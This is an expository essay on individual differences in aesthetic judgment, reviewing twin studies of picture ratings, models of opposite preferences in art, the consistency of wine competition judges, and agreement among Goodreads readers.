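Bignardi and colleagues first divided the variance in the ratings, using only one twin from each pair. Differences between individuals accounted for 69 percent of the variance for abstract images, 35 percent for scenes and 44 percent for faces. These figures include both private taste and the rater effect. Adding the same two parts in Leder and colleagues' experiment gives 60 percent for abstract paintings and 36 percent for faces, which is fairly close given that the pictures and the people were quite different.

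Averaged over the three kinds of picture, the ratings of the two people in a pair correlated at 0.64 for identical twins, 0.60 for non-identical twins and 0.54 for unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. So identical twins, who share their genes and grew up in the same home, agreed about pictures only a little more than unrelated people did.

We can estimate this roughly from the twin data. Under the rating equation, the strangers' 0.54 is shared taste. Identical twins have another 0.10 in common and non-identical twins another 0.06. If genes contribute A and the family environment C, then A + C is 0.10 and A/2 + C is 0.06, so A is 0.08 and C is 0.02. Of the 46 percent of variation that strangers do not share, about 8 points are associated with genes and 2 with the family environment. The other 36 are noise and private taste that even identical twins don't share.

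The differences between identical and non-identical twins are small enough that they may not hold from one sample to the next. For faces, the difference was statistically significant in Sutherland's sample but not in Germine's.

Even if the overall figure is low, genes could have a stronger influence on a particular preference. Bignardi and colleagues cite a study of 2,160 Finnish women, twins and their sisters, which estimated that genes accounted for 38 percent of the differences in how much they liked masculine features in men's faces. That study measured which faces the women preferred, not how typical their ratings were.

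### Why some people have more typical taste

Genes had a larger influence on taste-typicality itself and on how generously people rated pictures overall. The table gives the percentage of the differences between people that was associated with genes, with the second sample's figure in brackets where available.

| | Taste-typicality | Overall generosity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract images | 0% | 32% |
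| Scenes | 36% (30%) | 26% (31%) |
| Faces | 33% (31%) | 41% (32%) |

The exception is typicality for abstract images, where Bignardi and colleagues attribute 29 percent of the differences to twins' shared environment and none to genes. They wonder whether taste in other man-made things, such as art and music, might also be free of genetic influence.

The genetic estimate of zero for abstract images is less certain than it looks. A model that allowed for both genes and a shared environment gave a confidence interval for the genetic part that ran up to 37 percent, as high as the estimates for scenes and faces. Sutherland's twins did not rate abstract images, so there was no second sample to check the result against.

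Noise in a person's ratings weakens their correlation with the average, so a careless rater looks less typical than a careful one with the same taste. If carefulness runs in families, typicality will seem to as well. Bignardi and colleagues reduced this problem by subtracting each person's typicality on a task unrelated to beauty. The genetic part fell slightly, to 28 percent for scenes and 29 percent for faces, so carelessness is probably not the main explanation for it.

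People with typical taste in scenes also tended to have typical taste in faces, and the genetic influences on the two were correlated at 0.53. Having typical taste therefore seems to be a fairly general trait, but a person's preference for one picture over another depends mostly on things that even twins don't share.

### Different emphasis and opposite preference

The twin studies measure how much people's tastes differ and where the differences come from, but not what form they take. Two people may both like bright colours in a painting but to different degrees, or one may like them while the other dislikes them. Someone else may love one harbour scene because she grew up by that harbour. The beholder index does not separate these cases, because all of them are part of the rater-by-item effect.

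Higashi turned each possibility into a statistical model and compared how well the models predicted people's judgments in ten public datasets, with about 20,000 raters in all. Most of the datasets contain ratings of faces, artworks, photographs or jokes. For ratings, the basic formula is:

predicted rating = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₈f₈

Each f is the item's position on one of eight unnamed qualities that the computer works out from the data. Each weight w sets how much that quality raises or lowers a rating, and b is a constant. The four models differ in how much of this can vary from person to person, and each allows everything the previous one allows. The weights below are invented and apply to two named qualities, a recognisable subject and bright colour.

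| Model | What can differ between people | Weights for subject and colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No individual differences | Nothing in the weights | +2 and +1 for everyone |
| Different emphasis | How much each quality counts | +1 and +2 for one person |
| Opposite preference | Also whether a quality raises or lowers the rating | −1 and +1 for one person |
| Item-specific quirks | Also the liking for particular items | −1 and +1, plus 2 points for one harbour scene |

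Two people who both like recognisable subjects and bright colour can still choose different paintings if they weight those qualities differently. Suppose one painting scores 1 for subject and 0 for colour, and another scores 0 and 1.5. A person with weights of +2 for subject and +1 for colour prefers the first painting, by 2 to 1.5. A person with weights of +1 and +2 prefers the second, by 3 to 1.

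Higashi tested the models on people they had not been trained on. The program condensed some of a new person's judgments into four numbers, used these to set the person's weights, and then predicted their other judgments. If allowing opposite preferences improves the predictions, differences in emphasis alone do not describe the raters well enough.

### Faces

In most of the face datasets, differences in emphasis were enough to model individual taste, without opposite preferences. One of these datasets, the London Set, contains attractiveness ratings of 102 faces by about 2,500 people. Other people's average ratings correlated 0.590 with a new person's ratings. Adjusting the emphasis to fit 20 of that person's own ratings raised the correlation to 0.622, and allowing opposite preferences added only 0.001.

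One experiment was a clear exception. In it, 1,751 people arranged faces on a screen, placing those with similar personalities close together. Allowing different emphasis barely improved the predictions, while allowing opposite preferences improved them by 0.018. A second experiment of the same kind, with faces of several races, showed the reverse pattern. Higashi cannot yet explain the exception.

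Comparing the models can also miss real opposite preferences, because the different-emphasis model may learn the same quality twice, once as an advantage and once as a drawback, and weight the two differently for different people. Higashi therefore added a more direct test, which calculated each rater's weights from that rater's own ratings and compared them with the population's. The best evidence comes from a dataset in which 60 Chinese raters each rated 5,500 faces. Nobody's weights ran opposite to the population's overall, and making everyone's weights follow the population's direction hardly affected the predictions. The weights are very precise because each person gave so many ratings, but 60 people is a small sample.

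Adding item-specific quirks did not help either. It cut the London model's correlation from 0.441 to 0.203 on faces left out of training. But this is poor evidence that quirks are rare. The model estimates each quirk from the same four numbers that summarise the person's taste, so it can only find quirks that similar people share. If you like a face because it reminds you of your first boyfriend, that liking is treated as noise. Higashi tested the quirks model only on faces, so we don't know whether quirks matter more for art.

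### Abstract and figurative art

The ratings of art come from LAPIS, a dataset in which about 550 people rated 11,723 artworks in 26 styles from 0 to 100. The average person rated about 500 works. In this dataset, allowing opposite preferences did improve the predictions. With 100 of a person's ratings, allowing different emphasis raised the correlation from 0.435 to 0.554, and allowing opposite preferences raised it to 0.575.

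Most of the disagreement was along a single dimension, from abstract to figurative art (art with recognisable subjects), which accounted for 64 percent of the variation in people's weights. The population as a whole leaned towards figurative art, but 28 percent of raters leaned towards abstract art. Each person's preference was consistent within the study. When Higashi split the artworks in half, preferences in the two halves had a correlation of 0.96.

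The distribution of preferences had one peak, with most people near the middle and gradually fewer toward either extreme. The average was 0.62 standard deviations to the figurative side of no preference, and a bell curve centred on that average has about 27 percent of its area on the abstract side. So the 28 percent who preferred abstract art are roughly what we'd expect if people varied continuously around a mild average preference for figurative art, without a separate group of abstract art lovers.

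Higashi checked this with simulated raters. When their preferences varied continuously, the models behaved much as they did with the real data. When a tenth of the raters instead formed a separate group with reversed preferences, allowing for opposite preferences helped much less.

Most raters with the opposite preference on this one quality still agreed with the population about other qualities. With all the qualities taken together, only 9.6 percent of the LAPIS raters had weights that pointed away from the population's.

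People can agree weakly without having opposite preferences. They agreed even less about jokes than about art, but allowing for opposite preferences in the model hardly improved its predictions for jokes. In one dataset of photographs, 29 percent of raters had preferences opposite to the population's, favoring still lifes and close-ups over the landscapes and buildings that most people liked. In another, opposite preferences made no clear difference, and Higashi could not establish why.

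Higashi did not preregister the study by publishing the hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Higashi developed the four models after analyzing the first dataset, and explained the art results after seeing them. The art results are therefore exploratory, which makes the one check on new raters more important.

### The same artworks with different raters

The new raters come from *XPASS-Vis*, a dataset that Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues (2026) built to study whether people's tastes carry over from one kind of picture to another. For it, 129 people rated 2,345 artworks from LAPIS, along with fashion photographs and landscapes. Most were Japanese or Chinese nationals whom Hayashi and colleagues recruited through the mailing list of one Japanese institute, and they were between 20 and 67 years old. Higashi describes them, less exactly, as mainly university students in Japan and China.

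These people differed from one another much less than the LAPIS raters did.

| | LAPIS raters | XPASS-Vis raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain in correlation from different emphasis | 0.123 | 0.028 |
| Further gain from opposite preferences | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| Loss when weights must follow the population's direction | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| Raters whose weights point the opposite way overall | 9.6% | 3.1% |

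The smaller sample does not explain the difference. When Higashi cut LAPIS down to 129 raters with about as many ratings each, the gain from different emphasis was still 0.093. The training data does not explain it either. A model trained on the LAPIS raters improved predictions for the XPASS-Vis raters by only 0.043, while one trained on the XPASS-Vis raters improved predictions for the LAPIS raters by 0.085.

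The 28 percent figure applies only to the people who rated LAPIS, so it doesn't show that 28 percent of people prefer abstract art. It is also too early to conclude that art divides people into opposite tastes while faces do not. Higashi makes the same point, and concludes only that particular combinations of pictures and raters produced different kinds of disagreement. Culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale could each explain the difference between the two samples. The procedure might matter too, since the XPASS-Vis raters also answered nine questions about their emotions for every picture.

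Hayashi and colleagues also found that people agreed about as much on art as on landscapes, which complicates the idea that people agree less about art. The index of agreement was 0.24 for art, 0.23 for landscapes and 0.19 for fashion, and people were about equally consistent with themselves on all three. But the landscapes were clips from videos of people walking around in 101 countries, which are not much like the natural scenery that Vessel and colleagues used.

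A better test would have the same people rate both faces and artworks. None of Higashi's datasets include both, but in Leder and colleagues' experiment in Vienna, everyone rated both kinds of picture twice. Their data could show whether the same women differed only in emphasis about faces but held opposite preferences about paintings, although 95 raters may be too few for a firm answer.

In the XPASS-Vis ratings, people whose preferences in art ran against the majority's were no more likely than anyone else to go against the majority on fashion or landscapes. But how closely a person followed the majority overall did carry over from one kind of picture to another, with correlations of 0.19 to 0.29. This fits the twin studies, where typicality was also a fairly general trait.

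Hayashi and colleagues argue that personal taste carries over from one kind of picture to another. They trained models on a person's ratings of one kind and used them to predict the same person's ratings of a second kind, without using any ratings of the second kind. The best method reached an average rank correlation of 0.28, about 60 percent of what a model achieved when trained directly on the second kind. This is weak evidence that personal taste carries over, because a model can reach 0.28 just by learning what most people like. A model that predicted only average taste, trained on the second kind of picture, reached 0.42.

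### Predicting a person's taste from a few ratings

Higashi's models usually needed only 10 to 20 judgments of faces, artworks or jokes from a new person to improve their predictions of that person's other judgments. For photographs, predictions improved after 100 ratings but not after 20. In the Chinese face dataset, even 500 ratings made no difference, because the raters agreed so closely that the average already predicted everyone's ratings well.

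The gains were modest. The correlation rose mostly by 0.02 to 0.04 for faces, while 20 ratings raised it by about 0.09 for the LAPIS artworks. These gains look small partly because other people's average rating already predicts much of what anyone thinks. Higashi therefore also tested whether the model could predict which of two items a person rated higher when the items had nearly equal average ratings, so the average couldn't help. The different-emphasis model was right 57 percent of the time for the London faces and 62 percent for the artworks, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

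Noise also limits how accurate any model can be. In the face-arranging experiment with several races, two parts of a person's arrangements correlated at only 0.309. The model did slightly better, at 0.338, because it could combine the person's judgments with what it had learned from everyone else's.

Some of what the models learn about a person may be temporary. In the same experiment, Higashi estimated each person's four numbers from separate parts of one session, and the estimates agreed at 0.77. When people repeated the task on a later day, agreement with the first session fell to 0.49. Most of the other datasets have no repeat session on a later day, so their individual differences may include passing moods.

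Higashi also tried to predict people's characteristics from their fitted tastes, mostly without success. In the London Set, the four numbers explained 71 percent of the variation in how much people preferred male to female faces. But using them to classify raters into four groups by sex and sexual orientation was only 33 percent accurate, compared with 25 percent by chance. In LAPIS, the four numbers explained more than 80 percent of the variation in liking for abstract art, but did not predict a person's age, sex or interest in art.

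Since people's tastes reveal so little about their demographics, predicting tastes from demographics should also be hard. Hayashi and colleagues gave three language models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, each rater's personal details and asked them to predict that person's ratings. Their average rank correlations were between 0.24 and 0.28. The model of average taste, which used no information about the person, reached 0.42, and a model that was also given 100 of the person's own ratings reached 0.47. The comparison was uneven, because the language models were given no example ratings and the other two had been trained on thousands. The language models may have done badly both because they had no information about what these raters liked on average and because a person's age, education and personality are a poor guide to which paintings they enjoy.

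## Wine judges tasting the same wine twice

People rating something for the second time are less likely to recognise a wine than a painting. Competition organisers can pour one wine into several unmarked glasses, scatter them among the other entries, and have the judges score each glass as if it were a new wine. These repeated glasses are called blind replicates. Because the wine is the same, any difference between a judge's scores for it comes from the judge's inconsistency or from the circumstances of the tasting, such as what was in the previous glass. Both count as noise in the rating equation.

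The judges must not know what they are drinking, because expectations change scores. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) describes an experiment in which judges rated New Jersey wines higher when they believed the wines came from California, and rated Californian wines lower when they believed the wines came from New Jersey.

### The California State Fair

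The best-known results from repeat tastings of the same wine come from the commercial wine competition at the California State Fair. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, analysed those from 2005 to 2008. Between 65 and 70 expert judges took part each year, working in panels of four. Each panel received a flight (a series of wines served together) of 30 glasses, including three poured from the same bottle.

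About 10 percent of the judges kept their scores for a repeated wine within one medal group. Another 10 percent sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The rest fell in between.

Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, perhaps because faults are easier to recognise than excellence. Bodington (2025), in *Wine Stars & Bars*, proposes a "vinegar axiom", which holds that even a poor judge can spot a very flawed wine and will agree with good judges about it. The scale may also contribute, since every wine below bronze, whether dull or undrinkable, gets the same "no award", while better wines are spread over several medals.

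Hodgson also tested each panel's scores with an analysis of variance, which checks whether each possible influence on the scores is larger than chance would produce. Only about half of the panels gave awards based solely on the quality of the wine. The other panels could have failed this test because one judge was generous or two judges had different tastes, even if the wines had a large effect on the scores.

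### How strict the test is

A judge can fall outside the 10 percent because of a very small difference in scores. Under the rules of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine, as described in Bodington's 2023 review, a wine needs 80 points out of 100 for bronze, 85 for silver and 90 for gold. A judge who gave the same wine 89 and then 90 would have moved it from silver to gold, and one who gave it 84 and then 90 would have moved it from bronze to gold.

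Other tests of consistency are easier to pass. In *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, Gawel and Godden (2008) used 15 years of scores from 571 people on an advanced tasting course in Australia, three quarters of them winemakers. The tasters knew that their consistency was being checked, but not which wines were repeats. Gawel and Godden called a taster reliable if the taster's first and second scores were significantly correlated.

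To measure judges' consistency, Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, preferred weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and subtracts the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means a judge is no more consistent than chance, 1 means perfect consistency, and Hodgson suggested that an expert should reach 0.7. Bodington's *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (2017) instead counted how many ranks each judge was from perfect consistency in four tastings.

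| Test | Judges who passed |
| --- | --- |
| Scores for a repeated wine stay in one medal group (Hodgson) | About 10% |
| Weighted kappa of at least 0.7 (Hodgson) | Under 30% |
| Within one rank of perfect consistency (*The Distribution of Ratings*) | About a third |
| Within two ranks of perfect consistency (*The Distribution of Ratings*) | About two thirds |
| Significant correlation, white wines (Gawel and Godden) | Half |
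| Significant correlation, red wines (Gawel and Godden) | Two thirds |

Wine experts do better than chance in this research, although people often cite it as proof that they don't. In Bodington's four tastings, judges gave replicates more similar ratings than chance would produce. A judge with a kappa of 0.5 fails Hodgson's standard but is still well above chance, and a taster without a significant correlation may have tasted too few repeats to show one. Most of Gawel and Godden's tasters gave different wines quite different scores and still came close to repeating them, so their consistency didn't come from giving every wine about the same score.

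Gawel and Godden suspect that tasters scored red wines more consistently because they used colour as a cue. A wine's colour looks the same in every glass, and intense colour tends to go with good flavour.

Still, wine judges are not very consistent. In 2012 Robert Ashton compared experienced wine judges with experts in other fields and put the average correlation between a judge's repeated ratings at about 0.5. Under the rating equation, this means about half of the variation in a typical judge's scores is noise. In a study by Leder and colleagues, women who were not art experts rated abstract paintings twice, a week apart, and reached a correlation of 0.71.

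*Judging reliability at wine and water competitions* (Berg, Mascha and Capehart, 2022) summarises studies which found that wine judges also agree with one another less than experts in other fields do, though more than they would by chance. The paper's own data come from an annual international bottled water competition, where the judges generally agreed more than they would by chance and, at best, about as much as the judges at some wine competitions.

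### Thirteen competitions

Hodgson (2009), in *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, looked at whether wines that win gold at one competition also win it at others. The data covered more than 4,000 wines. Of the 2,440 that were entered in more than three competitions, 47 percent won gold in at least one, but 84 percent of those gold medallists won no award in another.

These percentages are hard to interpret on their own, because each extra competition gives a wine another chance of winning gold or getting no award. Suppose every competition drew lots, giving gold to 12 percent of entries and no award to 35 percent. A wine that entered five competitions would have a 47 percent chance of at least one gold (1 − 0.88⁵), and 84 percent of the gold winners would get no award in at least one other competition. The rates are invented to fit Hodgson's results, but they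 show that lots could produce both of his percentages.

Wines of real and widely recognised quality could produce similar percentages, so Hodgson's direct comparison with chance is better evidence. If competitions recognise the same excellence, a wine that has won gold at one should be more likely than other wines to win gold at another. Hodgson found instead that winning gold at one competition was statistically independent of winning it at another, and he concluded that chance greatly influences which wines win gold.

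The independence result concerns only gold medals, which leaves out much of what judges decided. A wine that won silver everywhere would have a consistent record but no golds. Competitions might reliably separate good wines from poor ones and still fail to agree on the best. Drinks International's *Research questions wine judging* (2009) therefore went too far in reporting that winning a medal has more to do with "pure luck" than with objective assessment. So did the competition organiser who dismissed the findings as "hogwash", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*.

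The comparison also can't show how much of the disagreement was noise, because the competitions used different judges, who may have had different tastes or different standards for a gold medal.

### A score as one draw from many

A judge may score the same wine differently on a second tasting, so a recorded score is only one of several the judge could have given. Bodington (2024), in *Context and cross-section data improve analyses of wine ratings*, treats each rating as a single draw from a hidden probability distribution that differs for each judge and each wine.

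Bodington's example comes from a tasting in Stellenbosch, South Africa. Fifteen judges scored two flights of eight wines from 50 to 100, and each flight included one wine served three times. One judge gave the same Pinotage, a South African red, scores of 70, 75 and 80. If the wine had appeared only once, the organisers might have recorded a 70 and taken it as the judge's opinion. Yet the distribution Bodington fits to all three scores gives 70 a probability of only about 2 percent.

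Most judges taste each wine only once, so Bodington has to estimate the whole distribution of a judge's scores for a wine from a single score. His method starts with a flat distribution, in which every score is equally likely, and looks for a distribution close to both the flat one and the observed scores. If the judge has rated the wine n times, the flat distribution gets a weight of 1/(1 + n) and the observed scores get n/(1 + n). A single score therefore gets half the weight, and three scores together get three quarters.

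The 2024 version replaces the flat distribution with one based on the other judges' scores for the same wine, giving more weight to judges whose scores predict this judge's scores well. In the Stellenbosch data, this halved the error. Bodington also calculates that the new method is more than 99 percent more accurate than ignoring uncertainty, but that is easy to beat, since ignoring uncertainty means assuming that the judge would give exactly the same score every time.

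A single gold medal is a particularly poor guide to how the same judge will rate the same wine again. Bodington collected 557 triplicates (one judge's three ratings of the same wine) from the State Fair in which the judge gave at least one gold, and the ratings in them had a standard deviation of 3.1 ranks on a ten-rank scale. Part of this spread comes from the selection, because triplicates that contain a gold are more likely to include a rating that was unusually high by chance.

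Bodington (2017), in *Disentangling Wine Judges' Consensus, Idiosyncratic, and Random Expressions of Quality or Preference*, uses repeat tastings of the same wine to divide scores into three parts, which correspond closely to shared taste, private taste and noise. The model fitted the scores better than pure randomness would (p < 0.001). Bodington also showed that competitions would give different awards if they used the average score each judge would give a wine over many tastings instead of the score from a single tasting.

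The idiosyncratic part may come partly from judges using different criteria, since each judge could be perfectly consistent and still disagree with the others. In *Wine Stars & Bars*, Bodington recounts that judges discover these differences when they talk after a tasting. One gave priority to whether a wine was typical of its kind, another to quality, and another to "I liked it". Some adjusted their scores for what they guessed the wine cost.

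### Long flights and similar wines

Bodington's 2023 review lists palate fatigue, flavours that carry over from the previous glass, and the timing of breaks and meals as possible influences on scores at wine competitions. Some judges say they are tempted to give a dry, acidic wine a high score when it follows several sweeter, stronger ones, because it is refreshing. In one experiment the review cites, knowledgeable tasters were more likely to be swayed by whether a wine came first or last than less knowledgeable ones were. The wine can also change as it warms up or as alcohol and other compounds evaporate.

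Testing judges with repeat pours of the same wine in a long flight probably makes them look less consistent than they would be with two glasses at a quiet table. But judges award medals under competition conditions, so noise under those conditions is the right thing to measure when deciding how much to trust a medal.

Competition wines are also fairly similar in quality, because producers tend to enter wines they think might win. This lowers correlations even when the judges are no noisier. Suppose a judge's noise and stable opinions of the wines each have a variance of 1. Retest reliability is then 0.5. If the same judge, with the same noise, tastes a wider range of wines, so that the stable opinions have a variance of 4, retest reliability rises to 0.8. This may explain some of the gap between wine judges and the women in Vienna, since Leder and colleagues deliberately chose both well-liked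 and less-liked paintings.

The white wines at the 1976 Judgment of Paris, a tasting of Californian and French wines, show the opposite effect. Pairwise agreement among the eleven tasters averages about 0.44, calculated from the correlations in *Wine Stars & Bars*. One of the ten wines, from the David Bruce winery, scored a total of 42 points when the next lowest scored 88, and one wine that nearly everybody disliked can raise agreement considerably. The tasters also talked to one another while scoring, and two tasters' scores correlated at 1.00.

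The similarity of the entries excuses the judges more than it justifies the medals. A competition is supposed to find the best among similar wines, so it doesn't help much that the judges could have told very different wines apart.

### Screening and weighting the judges

Since some judges are much more consistent than others, competitions could use only the consistent ones. Hodgson and Cao (2013), in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, designed an accreditation test based on whether a judge gives similar awards to identical wines. The test can require the same award or allow a number of adjacent ones, and they calculated the chance of passing each version by luck. Few judges at a major competition passed. Many who failed had long careers in the wine industry, which led Hodgson and Cao to doubt that experts can judge consistently in competitions.

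Screening judges for consistency helps only if those who are consistent one year are also consistent the next. Cicchetti's *Evaluating the value of replicate tastings of a given wine* tested whether consistency carries over even to other wines in the same tasting. Members of the American Association of Wine Economists tasted three glasses of one wine and single glasses of five others. Those who scored the repeated wine reliably were also substantially more reliable on the other wines when tasting Sauvignon Blancs, but only minimally more reliable when tasting Pinotages. If consistency barely carries over from one Pinotage to another, assuming that it carries over from one year to the next would be risky. Bodington argues in *Wine Stars & Bars* that a judge's consistency varies, because even inconsistent judges sometimes agree unanimously.

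Most competitions pour each wine only once, so they can't measure noise directly. Bodington (2021), in *Rate the Raters*, proposed checking judges against one another instead. He compared each of 54 judges' ratings with the other judges' ratings, using 2,811 wines from a commercial competition. Most judges' ratings correlated strongly and positively with their colleagues' ratings, but about 10 percent of judges gave ratings that were indistinguishable from random ones. In State Fair data from 2019, the correlations between pairs of judges were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7.

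Bodington argues that a judge whose scores can't be told apart from random numbers should have no influence on the results. This makes sense if the judge is scoring at random. But a judge who consistently loves wines that the others dislike would also fail to match their ratings. Comparing judges with one another can't separate the two cases, so it could exclude a judge for having unusual taste.

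Bodington singles out Gallagher and Spurrier, the organisers of the Judgment of Paris wine tasting, as the two tasters whose scores agreed least with everyone else's. Yet Gallagher's scores correlated with those of two judges, Bréjoux (0.70) and Vannequé (0.62). With only ten wines, these correlations could be due to luck, but they could also reflect a taste that a few of the judges shared.

A less drastic remedy is to keep every judge but give the noisier ones less weight. Under a rule that the statistician William Cochran published in 1937, each judge's weight is 1 divided by the variance of that judge's scores around their expected value. A judge with a variance of 1 counts four times as much as a judge with a variance of 4. The economists Carayol and Jackson estimate each reviewer's accuracy and bias and adjust the ratings for both. Their method ranks the wines from the 1976 tasting differently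 than the original averages did.

Bodington also changes the 1976 ranking by replacing total scores with a Plackett–Luce model, which treats each judge's ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks a favourite from all ten wines, then a favourite from the remaining nine, and so on. By the count he uses, Chateau Montelena from California and Meursault Charmes from France both totalled 130.5 points, but the judges disagreed much more about Montelena, whose scores had a standard deviation of 5, against 1.3 for the Meursault. Under the model, the Meursault had a 27 percent chance of being a judge's top choice and Montelena 24 percent. A statistical test rules out that all ten wines were equally likely to come top, but it doesn't show that these two had different chances.

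To count as an improvement, a new ranking should predict something the old one does not, such as how a new panel would score the wines. Carayol and Jackson provide some evidence of this from more than 45,000 ratings of Bordeaux wines sold *en primeur*, before bottling. Their estimates of quality predicted the wines' prices even after they controlled for the ratings of prominent experts. Prices also responded more to the ratings of the more accurate experts. But prices depend partly on what critics write, so these results don't prove that the method finds the wines people would enjoy most.

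### What averaging can and cannot remove

Competitions can also reduce noise by averaging more scores, which doesn't require deciding which judges are good. Gawel and Godden found that combining the scores of three tasters made ratings of red wine more consistent, though the improvement was less clear for white wine. Averages of amateur ratings can also be informative. In *Crowdsourcing the assessment of wine quality*, Kopsacheilis, Analytis and colleagues (2022) analysed about 85,000 ratings of red Bordeaux from the app Vivino and found that they correlated substantially with conventional assessments of quality. However, Vivino users can see the label, so some of this agreement may reflect the wines' reputation.

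If one judge tastes the same wine twenty times, averaging the scores cancels most of the noise and gives a result close to that judge's stable opinion. Averaging one score from each of twenty judges cancels most of their private tastes along with the noise. This gives a good estimate of the group's average opinion, but a judge who hates oaky wine will still hate it, however many other people's scores are included.

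Whole groups can differ in this way too. Asterisk's *Is Wine Fake?* describes an analysis of 6,175 blind tastings in which ordinary drinkers liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones. Experts tended to rate a wine that cost ten times as much about seven points higher out of 100. That preference was not quite statistically significant on its own, but the experts clearly did not share the ordinary drinkers' mild dislike of expensive wine. Noise alone would weaken the link between price and enjoyment in both groups, but it would not make them respond differently to price. Adding more experts would give a more precise estimate of what experts like, but it would not bring the average closer to what ordinary drinkers like.

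## Agreement over books, films, poems and jokes

Large collections of book and film ratings can show how much taste people share, and for books the amount is small. They can't separate private taste from noise, because they hold only one rating per person for each work. Blind repeat ratings are also harder to collect for novels than for wine, since readers know when they are rereading a novel, while competition judges can be served the same wine twice without being told.

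Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025), in *Are some books better than others?*, studied ratings on Goodreads, a website where readers give books one to five stars. They picked user accounts at random and took up to 20 ratings from each, for a total of 566,121 ratings of 49,674 books by 67,012 readers. Differences between books accounted for 3.5 percent of the variance in the ratings, and differences between readers for 30.3 percent.

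Before the study, Rosenbusch and Korthals had used earlier results for written jokes to predict a share of 5 to 9 percent for books and 30 to 38 percent for readers. The readers' share fell within the predicted range, but the books' share was lower than predicted. They conclude that "extreme perspectivism" is justifiable. On this view, a rating can accurately record how much one reader enjoyed a book, but books have no general quality worth measuring. On the milder view, each rating is a noisy sign of a book's quality, and averaging many ratings reveals that quality.

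### What the readers' 30 percent measures

The rater effect accounts for 30.3 percent of the variance, but we can learn little from it about which books a reader prefers. Another 66 percent includes private taste mixed with noise.

To see how much readers agree about which books are better, we can leave out the rater effect. Books then account for 3.5 of the remaining 69.7 points, or about 5 percent. Under the rating equation, two readers' ratings of the same books would therefore correlate at about 0.05. The table shows the same calculation for the smaller samples that Rosenbusch and Korthals also analysed.

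| Ratings analysed | Books | Readers | Everything else | Books' share without the rater effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ratings | 3.5% | 30.3% | 66.2% | 5.1% |
| Written fiction only | 3.2% | 29.6% | 67.2% | 4.6% |
| Least-rated half of the books | 3.2% | 40.8% | 56.0% | 5.5% |
| Without readers who always give the same rating | 4.3% | 23.1% | 72.6% | 5.6% |
| Readers who like the genre | 3.9% | 22.6% | 73.5% | 5.0% |
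| Practised reviewers | 7.7% | 18.2% | 74.1% | 9.4% |
| Written reviews | 4.1% | 13.9% | 82.0% | 4.8% |

The readers' share ranges from 14 to 41 percent, depending on which ratings are included. The last column stays close to 5 percent for everyone except practised reviewers. The claim that ratings depend up to ten times more on the reader than on the book therefore mostly reflects how people use the star scale. The low agreement about which books are better is a separate finding, and it varies much less with the choice of ratings.

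Rosenbusch and Korthals restricted one analysis to readers who like a book's genre, because "genre tourists" might lack the practice to judge it well. They kept a rating only if the reader had given at least two books of the same genre four or five stars. That left 433,149 ratings, and agreement hardly changed. People who love crime novels, for example, evidently don't agree much about which ones are best.

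The 5,464 practised reviewers, who had each rated more than ten books and written more than five reviews, agreed nearly twice as much as readers in general. They may have learned similar standards, or they may rate more carefully, which would reduce the noise in their ratings without making their tastes more alike.

Goodreads doesn't check whether people have read the books they rate, and some may hand out stars to impress others. Rosenbusch and Korthals therefore also studied 58,199 written reviews, which take more effort, and used a language model to label each one positive or negative. The reviewers' share was less than half as large as for the stars, as you would expect if much of the original 30 percent came from habits in using the scale. The books' share was about the same. (These percentages assume a continuous scale of approval behind the two labels, so they are only roughly comparable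 with the others.)

People might still notice the same strengths and weaknesses in a book and differ only in how much they care about them. To test this, Rosenbusch and Korthals used GPT-4o to identify what 26,699 reviews of fiction mentioned, such as the characters, the author's style, or feeling bored, confused or addicted. A reviewer was about 1.5 times as likely to mention feeling addicted to a book if another reviewer of that book had mentioned it, and twice as likely if they had mentioned it themselves when reviewing a different book. Other topics showed the same pattern.

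Rosenbusch and Korthals suggest that readers use entirely different criteria, rather than weighting the same ones differently. The evidence is weak, because reviews reflect what people habitually write about as well as what they notice. A reader can be bored by a book and not mention it. Summarizing the plot, which has nothing to do with taste, was among the habits most characteristic of particular reviewers.

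### Testing extreme perspectivism

Without repeat ratings, we can't separate private taste from noise in the 66 percent, but we can assume a plausible amount of noise. If readers were as consistent as experienced wine judges, whose repeated scores correlate at about 0.5, stable taste would make up half of the 69.7 percentage points left after removing the rater effect. Shared taste would be a tenth of that stable taste, which gives a beholder index of 0.9.

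Star ratings could be noisier than wine scores. In one of the face datasets that Higashi analysed, seven people rated 5,500 faces twice on a 1-to-5 scale. After removing each rater's generosity and each face's general popularity, the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.12. If the 66 percent of variance on Goodreads were that noisy, private taste would account for about 8 percent of the total variance, still more than twice as much as shared taste, and the index would be about 0.7. So even with that much noise, Goodreads readers probably don't mostly share their taste.

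A bigger problem is that readers choose their own books. Suppose nearly everyone would give a thriller four stars, but only one person in ten would enjoy an experimental novel. If only those people read the novel, it may also average four stars, even though the thriller has much wider appeal. Choosing also hides private taste, because people who would hate a book seldom read it. And someone who is good at picking books she will love looks like a generous rater, so the rater effect includes some of her private taste.

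The analysis of readers who like the genre doesn't solve this problem, since it selects even more strongly for people who probably expected to enjoy the book. A better experiment would assign books to readers at random. The variance in both shared and private taste would probably increase, and it is hard to predict which would increase more.

Publishers have also filtered the books. Rosenbusch and Korthals point out that most people would see faults in a book full of accidental grammatical errors and contradictions, but professional authors can remove these fairly easily. Removing the worst writing from a set makes taste look less shared, just as removing the best and worst poems did in the invented table. Rosenbusch and Korthals also cite an experiment on the advice to "show, don't tell", in which readers found descriptive sentences more interesting and engaging than abstract versions of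 them. People can evidently agree about writing when the examples differ in ways most of them care about.

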